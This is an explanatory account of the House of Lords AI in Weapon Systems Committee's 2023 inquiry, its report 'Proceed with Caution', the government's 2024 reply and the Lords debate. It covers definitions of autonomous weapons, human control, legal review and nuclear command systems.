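# The House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems, 2023, and what came of it

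## How the inquiry began and what its witnesses said, 2023

The AI in Weapon Systems Committee was a temporary committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. It studied the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, especially weapons that can find and attack a target with little or no human help. The committee worked through most of 2023 and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December.

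These weapons are commonly called autonomous weapon systems (AWS), but there is no generally agreed definition of the term. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute defined an AWS as a weapon that can select a target and apply force without human intervention once someone has activated it. He was speaking on 30 March 2023, in one of the thirteen hearings transcribed in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Such a weapon need not use AI. An anti-personnel mine fits the definition, and so does a drone that compares its camera image with a stored target profile and attacks when the two match.

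The Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s Defence AI Strategy of 2022 set out a spectrum of autonomy with five steps, from human operated to highly autonomous. Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, a member of the committee, later described it in Parliament as a framework for the different relationships between humans and machines (Hansard, 2024). Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, gave the committee examples of how levels of autonomy differ. Depending on how much is at risk, designers can program a machine to ask permission before it acts, to act and then report, or to act without reporting.

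International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as it does to other weapons. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. Even before any fighting, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. This check is known as an Article 36 review.

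### British policy before the inquiry

On 15 June, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed for the committee the assurances British ministers had given about autonomous weapons over the previous decade. In 2013 Lord Astor, speaking for the government, said the MOD had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". In 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told AI researchers who wanted a ban that fully autonomous systems did not exist and might never do so.

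The MOD's definition of "autonomous" at the time required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", and the MOD classed weapons that followed identifiable rules as merely "automated". In 2018 an earlier Lords committee, on AI in general, found this definition out of step with those of other governments. Airforce Technology reported that the committee had advised Britain to adopt a definition the same as, or similar to, the one used elsewhere, and had warned about "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

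The MOD changed its approach in 2022, when it issued a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, alongside the Defence AI Strategy. The statement set out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The MOD also announced an Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members came from universities, industry, civil society and the MOD itself, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the new policy called for "context-appropriate human involvement". The test was now what people were doing rather than how intelligent the machine was, but the MOD did not specify what each context would require.

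### The committee and its methods

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the 2018 committee, proposed the new one. The Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) records that he had co-chaired a parliamentary meeting on autonomous weapons in September 2022. The Lords appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, and it issued its call for evidence on 6 March, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*. Its remit was "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems".

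The chair, Lord Lisvane, was a former Clerk of the House of Commons who had spent six years in the 1980s as clerk of its defence committee. The other members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary; Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister; Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces; the Bishop of Coventry; and Lord Triesman, a mathematician by training who had run a trading floor at an investment bank. In *Proceed with caution* (2023), Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, complained that the panel came entirely from the political and military establishment. The complaint is fair about the members, but the witnesses came from a much wider range of backgrounds.

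Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute were the committee's specialist advisers. Calder also gave evidence. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) records that members visited Cambridge and Scotland. They also visited the military's Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood. Drone Wars UK, which submitted evidence itself, counted 35 oral witnesses and nearly 70 written submissions. The witness lists for twelve of the thirteen hearings contain about 30 names, so the figure of 35 is plausible.

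### What counts as autonomous

Russell complained that British policy renounced nothing. He told the committee that if a weapon must have something like human intelligence before it counts as autonomous, then "you have already defined the empty set with your definition". Britain could promise never to build such weapons and still build everything that other countries call autonomous. He thought only this could explain why the government opposed a treaty against weapons it said it would never use. He added that the definitions favoured by the United Nations and the United States were close to each other, and that both depended on whether a weapon could locate, select and engage human targets without human intervention.

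Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a harsher version of the charge on 27 April. She told the committee that states had written their definitions "cynically", with "almost sci-fi requirements", which left them room to develop and test these weapons under another name. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute said that manufacturers do something similar when they advertise a weapon as fully autonomous to help sales, then withdraw the description when it draws publicity. His example was the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which a United Nations report had identified as the first autonomous weapon in use. Its autonomous functions can be switched on and off, so outsiders have trouble telling whether an operator used them. Russell had met the same problem in Geneva, where the Turkish ambassador denied that anyone had ever called the Kargu autonomous, although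 Russell had kept copies of the original advertisements.

By 2023 the MOD had decided against having any definition of autonomous weapons. It argued that "such terms have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that an "overly narrow definition could become quickly outdated" and hinder international talks. Hansard records both passages because Lisvane read them out to disagree with them. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, had left Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and had since worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Her evidence to the committee on 29 June gave some support to the MOD's concern about outdated definitions, as she said that techniques she had studied as AI at university were now routine computing. But she argued for defining the weapons by what they do without a person and leaving AI out of the definition, which would then not become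 outdated as software changed.

The critics disagreed about which systems were dangerous. Taddeo held that the danger came from systems that learn and adapt, not from autonomy alone, since armies have long had automatic weapons. Nolan thought even very simple autonomy was dangerous. She told a story from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a navy pilot on a training flight who fired what should have been a dummy missile. A simple automatic system on the aircraft, which had no way to register that this was an exercise, detected that the chosen tube was blocked and switched to one holding a live missile.

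Not all the witnesses thought a definition had to come first. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and another member of the campaign, said that treaty negotiations almost never begin with definitions and usually settle them along the way. Christian Enemark, professor of international relations at Southampton, thought Britain was already moving towards one. In May 2023 it had put its name to draft articles on AWS at the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the United Nations forum on the subject, and their preface used language close to that of the United States and the Red Cross. Yusef thought the same document was a step down. She said one article amounted to a statement that illegal weapons are illegal, and another shifted some of the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians.

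### Where the human comes in

Calder defined the terms the committee used. She described a weapon system as sensors that gather data, software that makes decisions, actuators that carry them out, and a communications network that connects these parts. A person "in the loop" can start or stop particular actions, while a person "on the loop" oversees the whole system without approving each event. Either arrangement can fail if the overseer gets bored, the communications link drops or lags, or a sensor reports false data. She advised the committee to ask where human agency lies in any system and which parts use AI, because AI that runs the air conditioning is much less worrying than AI that controls the firing.

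Ramchurn doubted that human supervision could work at all in fast engagements. He said it was irresponsible to ask people to make decisions alongside machines that decide in less than a second, and that drone pilots who have relied on automation through long quiet periods are unprepared when danger comes. Nolan agreed and gave an example from her own work. The week before, she had introduced a fault into her code because ChatGPT had reviewed it badly and she had accepted the change. Researchers call this tendency to trust the machine automation bias. The MOD's policy mentioned reducing or eliminating it. Nolan welcomed the mention but called elimination "probably a pipe dream".

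Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on teams of humans and machines, proposed that humans make their decisions earlier. In what he called prior control, a commander thinks through what may happen and sets instructions for each case before releasing the machine. The machine can also signal when it is uncertain, so that operators learn over time how far to trust it. Prior control answers Ramchurn's objection about speed, but it is open to one of Nolan's objections to the draft articles at the GGE. Those articles would have a commander anticipate the damage from an attack whose exact time, place and target the weapon chooses. Nolan objected that in systems with many interacting parts, the number of possible outcomes grows too fast for anyone to predict. Prior control therefore looks most workable for short missions in simple surroundings and least workable in cities.

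Witnesses differed over the MOD's phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Enemark thought it might catch on if someone defined it, and he praised the government for stating that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Yusef preferred "meaningful human control" because the MOD's wording did not specify which contexts count, who judges what is appropriate or how to verify it. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer at Oxford, was wary of both phrases. She told the committee on 22 June that "human control" is not a term of IHL. States could all agree that it is needed and still mean different things by it, so she preferred to go through the existing rules one at a time and settle what each requires of the person applying it.

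Witnesses disagreed about whether weapons will always need human control. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former commander of Joint Forces Command, said at the same hearing that human control was essential for now because machines make mistakes, but he could imagine a weapon reliable enough to do without it. Enemark argued a week later that only humans can judge proportionality, and called the idea of a machine doing so "philosophical nonsense, arguably". Houghton answered that others thought anything a human does could go on a silicon chip, and that Britain should in any case proceed cautiously until somebody had proved it. Enemark replied that nobody could prove an impossibility. A policy of keeping humans in control today satisfies both Deverell and Enemark, but they would disagree about a machine that had passed every test.

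### Escalation and cheap weapons

Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer and adviser to the prime minister who was then working for the technology company Fujitsu, compared military escalation to automated stock trading. He told the committee on 20 April that automated trades take about 0.004 seconds, and that exchanges guard against runaway errors with "speed bumps" that machines also oversee. He expected military AI to develop the same way, with some systems guarding others, and the overall risk of sudden escalation to stay "broadly flat". He acknowledged, however, that no regulator can impose a delay on an enemy. Trading firms accept delays, even though a millisecond can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because a regulator imposes them on everyone.

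Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, described a war game by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which teams of humans and machines faced each other and the conflict escalated quickly. Neither side knew how much the other had left to automatic systems, so each had reason to strike early. One tabletop exercise is weak evidence, though Dear's forecast rested on analogy alone. James Black of RAND Europe added that AI might lower the risk of escalation by helping governments understand how an adversary thinks. Charles Ovink of the United Nations disarmament office had earlier warned that the same speed leaves leaders less time to decide, and he worried most about cases involving nuclear-armed states.

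Russell thought the gravest danger was the number of weapons that could be used at once. Because an autonomous weapon needs no pilot, a small group could launch as many as it could buy. He imagined tens of thousands of small armed drones, each costing no more than a landmine, about £6, choosing victims by ethnicity, sex or age. People who said the weapons would keep soldiers safe were assuming that only one side would own them, which he called the sole ownership fallacy. He accepted that no treaty could stop the software from spreading and wanted one aimed at mass production of the hardware. It might require a physical gap between the computer on a remotely piloted weapon and its firing circuit, so that a software update could not make the weapon autonomous. His argument concerned anti-personnel weapons, and he said an autonomous submarine raised different questions.

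### Law, reliability and the case for going ahead

Dear made the most direct case for existing law. He said armies already had a framework for lethal force, and proposed measuring how often humans make mistakes in given scenarios, then running machines through the same scenarios. If the machines attacked fewer wrong targets and missed fewer right ones, he argued, it would be unethical to withhold authority from them. He said the army audits selection and training when a soldier goes wrong, and could audit a machine's training data in the same way. Black agreed that the structures were in place. Deverell said critics tend to compare a new weapon with perfection when they should compare it with the confusion of present-day war.

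Taddeo's objection applies directly to the audit. Responsibility in war means tracing an outcome to somebody's intention, and she held that AI prevents this because it is unpredictable and because a large, changing group of engineers builds it. Better knowledge would not solve the problem, since the unpredictability is inherent in the technology. Payne saw another problem with Dear's test, because a swarm of 10,000 drones has no human equivalent to measure it against.

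Boulanin said military planners hope autonomous weapon systems will offer benefits including speed, endurance and strikes precise enough to need less explosive. Ovink told the same hearing that nobody had yet demonstrated that these systems improve accuracy or reduce collateral damage. He also said it was unclear whether anyone had a proven method of testing systems that may behave differently when the same test is repeated.

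Russell said engineers can test whether a system tells one kind of object from another, although an enemy can fool it. Researchers had put faint markings on a plastic turtle that made an algorithm classify it as a rifle, and an army could print a pattern on a tank that made it register as an ostrich. He said proportionality is much harder to test because it depends on the whole military situation. When Browne pressed for a technical answer, Nolan explained that the judgement requires knowing what an attack is worth to the wider campaign, and a weapon in the field has only its sensors and its calculations.

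Yusef told the same hearing that image recognition sorts points on either side of a mathematical line and chooses the label with the highest score. She gave the example of a program that had labelled a cat as a dog. Lord Sarfraz said he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat himself, and she replied, "I assume you did not shoot it." She feared that after an attack on civilians, an army would point to calculations that were correct as arithmetic but wrong about the world. She also saw a gap in the Article 36 review, because a weapon that updates itself in the field is at some point no longer the weapon the lawyers approved.

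The campaigners wanted a legally binding treaty. Nolan said they were not asking anyone to give up missile defences, and her main question was whether autonomous systems should ever target people. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International wanted a ban on systems that target people and on any system beyond meaningful human control. When Hamilton asked what use a treaty would be without Russia, Yusef answered that governments write laws to set a standard, knowing that some will break them.

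Witnesses from industry and the government were more interested in moving ahead with the technology. Courtney Bowman of Palantir, an American data company with military customers, described software that searches satellite images for possible targets and passes them to people who decide. In its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023), Palantir asked members to look at AI in its wider operational setting. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, told the committee on 7 September that Britain would lose its edge over its adversaries unless it bought equipment faster. He favoured putting equipment into service at about 70% of the ideal and improving it from there. Paul Lincoln, a senior MOD official, said a new process had cut the average time to reach a software contract from about 240 days to 120. He conceded that some AI staff earned half or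 less of what private firms paid.

That haste fits poorly with other evidence. Russell had praised the defence industry for being slow and careful, unlike software companies that release a product the day after they write it, and Boulanin had counted the legal review among the safeguards that slow military buying down. The MOD can speed up contracts without reducing testing only if it protects the time for tests while it shortens everything else.

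Witnesses also disagreed about how close autonomous weapons were to being used. On 27 April Taddeo said that armies had already deployed them, while Coyle, at the same session, thought the world was about to. Russell said they were arriving slowly, and attributed this partly to caution about international humanitarian law. In late June Houghton told witnesses that "the committee wants to make progress and the witnesses want to add complexity". Hansard for April 2024 records him telling the Lords that the technical evidence was, if not outright conflicted, "extremely diverse in its views on risk and timescale", and that members had found it hard to shake off "a sense of residual ignorance of some killer fact".

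## What the committee recommended, December 2023

The committee accepted that Britain would use AI in weapons and thought the country could gain from it. It complained that the government had announced good principles but had not done enough to put them into practice. Its 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations appear in full in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

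The committee said that autonomous weapons using AI could be faster, more efficient and more accurate, and that these gains, "if realised", might reduce casualties (conclusion 13). But it added, in a passage that Drone Wars UK quoted, that "determining the net effect of AWS is difficult". In recommendation 14, it called for the kind of comparison Keith Dear had proposed, in which the government would measure these weapons against human operators and systems without AI, including the mistakes those make.

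The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee directed its sharpest criticism at the government's 2022 policy. The government had promised to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The committee agreed with that aim but wrote in *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), its summary for general readers, that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". In many of the 36 points, the committee asked the MOD to turn a stated principle into something outsiders can check, such as a definition, a testing standard or published minutes.

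### The two definitions and the Phalanx gun

The committee asked the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay" (recommendation 5). A fully autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and its operator need do nothing more. A partially autonomous system has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", for example when it identifies or classifies a target, intercepts it or attacks it.

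The committee reasoned that without a definition, Britain would struggle to make policy or take a full part in international talks. It noted that other states had written flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology (conclusion 4). Lord Browne later said that even a provisional definition would have helped. He told the Lords that the government was understood to use NATO's definition of "autonomous", which left words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined (Hansard).

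Lord Lisvane defended the wording in an interview with Army Technology, a defence trade publication. He said the committee had avoided technical detail and asked only whether a system "exhibits these behaviours". He thought the definition would survive foreseeable changes, and that states would need a way to agree an amendment if something unforeseen appeared. This reasonably answers the MOD's fear of an outdated definition, but a definition based on behaviour also covers old weapons that behave in the same way.

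Lord Hamilton told the Lords that sailors can operate the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, manually or as "a completely automated weapons system" that identifies incoming targets and opens fire. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, had earlier used the same gun to explain context-appropriate human involvement, according to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 7 September. He said Phalanx was "not fully autonomous" because somebody has to judge that there is a threat and switch it on. When he later took a question about weapons without human involvement to mean fully autonomous ones, Lord Fairfax of Cameron replied that Phalanx is fully autonomous once it is turned on.

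The committee's definition supports Fairfax. It covers what a weapon can do "once activated", so the officer's decision to switch on the gun comes too early to count. After that, Phalanx in automatic mode needs nobody to act, even if someone could step in and stop it. Its manual mode makes no difference, because the committee wrote "can", and a weapon with two modes can still do what its automatic mode does. On the same reading, the definition would cover the Kargu-2 drone if its autonomous functions do what its manufacturer once advertised, whether or not an operator had switched them on.

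The words "lethal force" are harder to apply. If they mean force capable of killing, Phalanx meets the definition whatever its target. If they mean force directed at people, it meets the definition when it fires at a piloted aircraft but not when it fires at a missile. Hamilton had raised the case of a piloted aircraft with Verity Coyle of Amnesty International on 27 April, and she answered that missile control systems already operated under IHL. When Lisvane suggested that she would ban the gun, she told the committee, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

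The first reading is more natural, since "lethal" describes the force and not the target. On that reading, Phalanx in automatic mode is fully autonomous, and Cartlidge's assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons would be wrong under the committee's definition. Paul Lincoln, the senior MOD official beside him, used a different test. He said that humans had programmed the situations in which Phalanx would fire, whereas a fully autonomous system would have no human accountability. Hardly any weapon could meet that description, because people always design weapons and send them into use. Stuart Russell had made the same complaint about the MOD's older definition.

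The "partially autonomous" category is much wider. The committee set no lower limit on the degree of autonomy, and autonomy in one critical function seems to be enough. Cartlidge named the Brimstone missile as another example of a weapon with some autonomy. One witness said in evidence that a definition based on how a weapon applies force would extend to air defences on warships and active protection systems on tanks. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, by Tom Watts, quotes the American delegation to the GGE on the "substantial State practice" of using autonomous functions over several decades. The category would therefore probably include much of Britain's air and missile defence, and any guided missile that selects its own target.

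There is a case for including so many weapons. Christian Enemark warned in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that people sometimes justify a weapon by saying it is not "fully autonomous", although giving AI only some of its functions might already reduce human control too far. A second category keeps such weapons under discussion, but it doesn't help identify which of them reduce human control too far.

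Neither label would by itself make a weapon unlawful. The government could adopt both definitions, classify Phalanx as fully autonomous and keep using it. But it would have to explain why the gun was acceptable, and could no longer answer questions about autonomous weapons by saying that Britain has no fully autonomous ones.

### Human control and legal review

The committee said the government must embed human control over both kinds of autonomous weapon at every stage from design to deployment, particularly in selecting and attacking targets (recommendation 11). It said the government must also build "meaningful human control" into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys, so that a person is clearly responsible for what happens on the battlefield (recommendation 24). Ministers would have to demonstrate that there was enough control for a weapon to comply with international humanitarian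 law (recommendation 21).

The committee gave two reasons for keeping people in control of deployment: legal compliance and what it called human moral agency. A machine that reliably obeyed the law, of the sort General Deverell could imagine, might resolve the legal concern, but moral agency would still require a person to make the moral choice, however well the machine performed.

In Recommendation 12, the committee also called for operators to be taught enough about a system's technology and limits to have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary", and to be trained in the law and in exercising their own judgement. This training addresses automation bias, because an operator who knows how a system fails has better grounds for distrusting it. It helps less in the fast engagements that worried Gopal Ramchurn, where control has to come mainly from limits that people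 set beforehand.

In Conclusion 10, the committee listed factors that determine whether human control is sufficient, including the complexity and transparency of the system, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long the system is deployed. A fully autonomous weapon could therefore meet the standard if its commander had restricted its use tightly enough before activation. The committee only noted the MOD's definitions of "context-appropriate" and "human involvement". It wrote of "context-appropriate human control" in one place and "meaningful human control" in another, and did not define either phrase in its recommendations.

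In Recommendation 22, the committee addressed the gap Taniel Yusef had pointed out in Article 36 reviews. It asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing weapons that keep learning after deployment, with thresholds that would trigger a new review.

The committee wanted thresholds because of what it heard at the September hearing. Lincoln said that a machine that had learned to do something "substantially different" would have to go back through the process. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, said the MOD was considering how to check learning systems in the field, but added, "We are probably not there yet". Neither could tell the Bishop of Coventry how long a review takes, and Cartlidge doubted that the MOD kept average times. Lincoln's test is also hard to apply to a system that changes in small steps,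 because each step may look too small to need a review. The committee left the MOD to set the threshold.

### An international agreement and a nuclear ban

In Recommendation 25, the committee called for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted states to agree what a system must do to comply with international humanitarian law, keep human moral agency at the centre of those criteria, and prohibit systems that fail them. It also wanted Britain to lead the effort.

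The committee was impatient with the existing talks. According to Drone Wars UK, it called Britain's wish to confine discussion to the GGE "surprising", given that the previous twelve months there had "led to no substantive results". Browne had told Cartlidge in September that the forum worked by consensus and that Russia had used that rule as an effective veto, while more than 90 countries supported a legally binding instrument. The UN secretary-general wanted one by 2026.

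The committee did not insist on a binding treaty and said in its press notice, UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*, that the outcome might instead be non-binding measures that clarified existing law. This flexibility made agreement seem more achievable, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for a prohibition, since a state could ignore a non-binding prohibition without breaking any new obligation. Yusef's complaint that the draft articles at the GGE restated existing law also applies in part to the committee's recommendation. The recommendation would add something new mainly through the criteria, if states could agree on how much human judgement the law requires.

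The committee was stricter on nuclear weapons. In recommendation 19, it asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces.

Lisvane described both the benefits and the risks of machine learning when he opened the Lords debate. It could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and protect nuclear systems against cyberattack. But it could also encourage an arms race or make a state more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, partly by shortening the time for decisions. An enemy might hack the system or poison its training data, and officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. One witness, whose evidence the UK Parliament published, thought the simplest argument for human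 control was "the avoidance of extinction". The witness wanted leaders to have accurate information and as much time as possible, and feared that attackers could use AI to fake signals in early warning systems.

The scope of the ban is unclear. Read literally, recommendation 19 would exclude AI from early warning and communications as well as from the decision to launch. Yet Lisvane told Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI might still feed into political and military decisions, and that what the committee found unacceptable was "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence in the nuclear sphere". The committee's reasons support the broader ban, because a president or prime minister with sole authority to launch can still act on a false warning produced by a machine. But the broader ban would also mean giving up the improvements in detection that Lisvane had acknowledged,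 and the committee did not estimate how that loss compares with the reduced risk from false warnings.

### The other recommendations

Several recommendations concerned threats from weapons held by others. The committee adopted Russell's phrase "sole-ownership fallacy" and said that Britain was doing too little to protect its own systems or counter an enemy's (recommendation 15). It noted that armed groups might build autonomous weapons from commercial drones and open-source software, and asked for defences to stop such attacks from succeeding and limits on the spread of the components (16–17). It also said that Britain should not use its own weapons in ways that raised the risk of unintended escalation (18).

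The committee also asked ministers to apply the principles of the Bletchley Declaration to defence (recommendation 3). The declaration is a statement on AI safety that came out of a British summit in November 2023. The committee wanted ministers to explain how they would implement at home the MOD's five ethical principles and the draft articles Britain had backed at the GGE (26), and to set out plans to lead on standards (27).

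The committee recommended that the MOD publish its annual spending on AI, because without figures nobody could judge whether the level was right or compare it with other countries' spending (recommendations 1–2). In the 2024 debate, Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who had not sat on the committee, doubted that this was workable, because AI would become so embedded in other equipment that its cost would be "financially impossible to demarcate".

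The committee found that real-world data for training autonomous weapons was limited in quantity and quality, and that outside suppliers might not let the MOD inspect their data. It asked for more resources, data-sharing with allies, and audits and independent certification of datasets (6–7). Copinger-Symes had given the example of a system trained mostly on pictures of an enemy tank against dark-green European countryside, which may not recognise the tank in a desert. The MOD could add artificial images of other landscapes, though he agreed with Browne that it could never remove bias completely.

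The committee conceded that testing a weapon against every possible scenario "may be impossible", but still wanted the MOD to bring only sufficiently reliable and predictable systems into service. It asked for testing standards that covered data quality, how people and machines work together, transparency and resilience (8–9).

The Lords committee proposed an independent committee of experienced executives to improve procurement. This group would recommend how to set clear objectives for AI systems and monitor them after deployment, with regular independent audits (28–29). If this required revolutionary change, the Lords committee said, "so be it; but time is short." It also told the government to solve the MOD's pay problem, through new salary scales or by borrowing staff from private companies (30–31). Both measures would affect safety as well as cost, because the MOD needs people who understand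 the software well enough to question what a supplier tells them.

The committee's remaining proposals dealt with openness. It said the MOD should publish the Ethics Advisory Panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report, and should have the panel examine how ethical principles work in armed conflict and in autonomous weapons (32–33). It also said ministers should engage with the public and give Parliament the time and information to scrutinise AI policy. The committee recognised that some of the information would be sensitive but said that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability" (34–35).

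### What the committee did not ask for

The prohibition in recommendation 25 depends on whether a system can comply with IHL. The committee did not seek a ban on all autonomous weapons, or on all fully autonomous ones, and it did not adopt Coyle's proposal to prohibit autonomous systems that target people. An autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers would therefore be acceptable if it met the agreed criteria and remained under meaningful human control.

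The committee also set no minimum level of human control. Its 36 points do not specify how long an operator must have to consider a target, how many weapons one person may supervise, or how large an area a weapon may search on its own. The committee wanted performance compared with that of humans but did not say what result would be acceptable. *Aspiration vs reality* says the necessary level of human involvement would vary with the system's design, its mission and where it was used, and leaves the MOD to work out that level.

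A single minimum level of human control for all weapons would be difficult to write. Requiring a person to approve every shot could make the Phalanx gun useless against a fast missile, but a rule loose enough to allow Phalanx would be far too loose for an armed drone over a city. The committee could have asked for separate minimums for different types of weapon and setting. Because it did not, Parliament had no fixed standard for judging whether the MOD had kept its promise of human control.

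### First reactions

Early press coverage stayed close to the committee's account. Computer Weekly led with the advice to "proceed with caution", and the UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare* repeated much of the press notice. During the inquiry, the UK Defence Journal had shown more interest in Phalanx, reporting Coyle's answer to Hamilton as a call to ban any system that targets humans.

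Army Technology presented the report as advice to win public support for wider use of autonomous weapons, but the committee had also asked for limits on that use. In the interview Lisvane called for a "complete reset" of procurement, because AI weapons might go from purchase to deployment in months, whereas a fast jet or frigate could take thirty years. He was cautious about claims that the new weapons would spare civilians. He thought they might be more selective and precise, but might also press an attack harder than a pilot worried about being shot down.

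Drone Wars UK had mixed views of the report. It thought some committee members had struggled with the technology, and that such a panel was never likely to oppose new weapons. It said the report was in many respects a road map for bringing AI into the armed forces. But it welcomed the committee's scepticism about the claimed benefits and thought the recommendation on human control was perhaps the most important. The following February, its *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the conclusions "hardly radical", though useful.

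The group read recommendation 25 as unequivocal support for a treaty, which overlooks the committee's willingness to accept non-binding measures. It also suggested that the committee's pressure might have influenced Britain's vote in November 2023 for a United Nations General Assembly resolution on the challenges raised by autonomous weapons. The vote came before the report, so any influence must have come from the inquiry itself. Browne had asked Cartlidge in September what Britain planned to do at the General Assembly, and the minister had replied only that it would continue to engage with other countries.

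## The government's reply and the Lords debate, February to April 2024

The government replied on 21 February 2024, nearly three weeks after the committee's two-month deadline (UK Parliament, *Government response to Proceed with Caution*, 2024). The Ministry of Defence ended the reply by claiming that the committee's advice to proceed with caution "mirrors the MOD's approach to AI adoption".

The government answered the 36 points under four themes and often did not say whether it accepted a recommendation. The table sorts the main recommendations by what the government committed to do.

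| Recommendation | Reply | What the government offered |
|---|---|---|
| Define autonomous weapons (5) | Refused | No official definition "at this time" |
| Swift international agreement (25) | Refused | Existing law and further talks at the GGE |
| Train operators (12) | Accepted | Training in technology, law and ethics |
| Publish the Ethics Advisory Panel's papers (32) | Mostly accepted | Minutes, membership and terms of reference |
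| Set testing standards (9) | Accepted in general terms | A review of existing standards, with updates "as necessary" |
| Meaningful human control (11, 24) | Accepted in words, changed in substance | Control through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Ban AI from nuclear command systems (19) | Replaced with a narrower pledge | Human political control of nuclear weapons |
| Review weapons that keep learning (22) | Accepted in part | A new review after "material changes", with no threshold |
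| Independent committee on procurement (29) | Left open | A promise to "examine options" |
| Publish annual AI spending (2) | Accepted in principle only | A search for better estimates |

The Lords debated the report and the reply on Friday 19 April (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Lord Lisvane began by welcoming six things. The government had committed itself to human control and accountability, was willing to license operators, and had promised to put its ethical principles into effect. It was also reviewing the role of the Ethics Advisory Panel, insisting on owning its data, and trying to make defence AI a more attractive career. "Two cheers so far", he said, before turning to what was missing.

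Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", but did not identify the errors.

### The case against a definition

The government's first argument was that a definition would add no legal protection, because IHL already prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who answered the debate, repeated that defining these weapons "will not strengthen their lawful use". But Lord Lisvane reminded the House that the committee wanted a definition mainly to help with policy and international talks. Lord Browne asked how ministers could regulate weapons without even provisional words to define them. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, said it was difficult to put together a plan or a strategy without a meaningful definition.

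The government acknowledged "the argument that definitions are an aid to policymaking and discussion". *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024), an article in Technology's Legal Edge by lawyers at DLA Piper with a contribution from Lord Clement-Jones, treats this as a concession. That reads a little too much into the sentence, though the government did not dispute the argument. Its appeal to existing law shows at most that Britain can do without a definition.

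The government was more concerned about how others might use an official definition. It saw a "strong tendency" to treat any such definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It accepted that the committee did not intend this, but called the prospect a threat to British defence interests at a time of war in Ukraine. The fear has some basis. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, counted almost 120 states in favour of a binding agreement. But the United States has a definition and still opposes codifying new rules, and Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, places Britain in the same group of states.

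Ministers had earlier made the opposite argument. In September 2022 the Bishop of Oxford asked whether Britain would support a treaty. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, replied that without international consensus on definitions a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons*, 2022). In 2024 the government cited the risk of a treaty as a reason to refuse a definition. The two answers are not strictly contradictory, since Goldie meant a definition that all states shared and the committee wanted a British one, but together they leave the government no obvious first step towards either a definition or a treaty.

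The government also objected to the committee's wording. It pointed out that the proposed definitions describe what a weapon could do at one stage of its life, regardless of the controls on it. A ban might then cover a weapon whose operators never let it act autonomously. This is a fair reading of the word "can", since a weapon like the Phalanx gun can act autonomously but also has a manual mode. But the breadth would be a problem only if somebody banned everything within the definition, which the committee had not proposed. The government could have offered its own wording, based on how the armed forces are allowed to use a weapon. Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer who backed the MOD, had the opposite worry, that a definition might leave out unforeseen developments. Browne suggested a provisional definition that ministers could revise, which would partly address both concerns.

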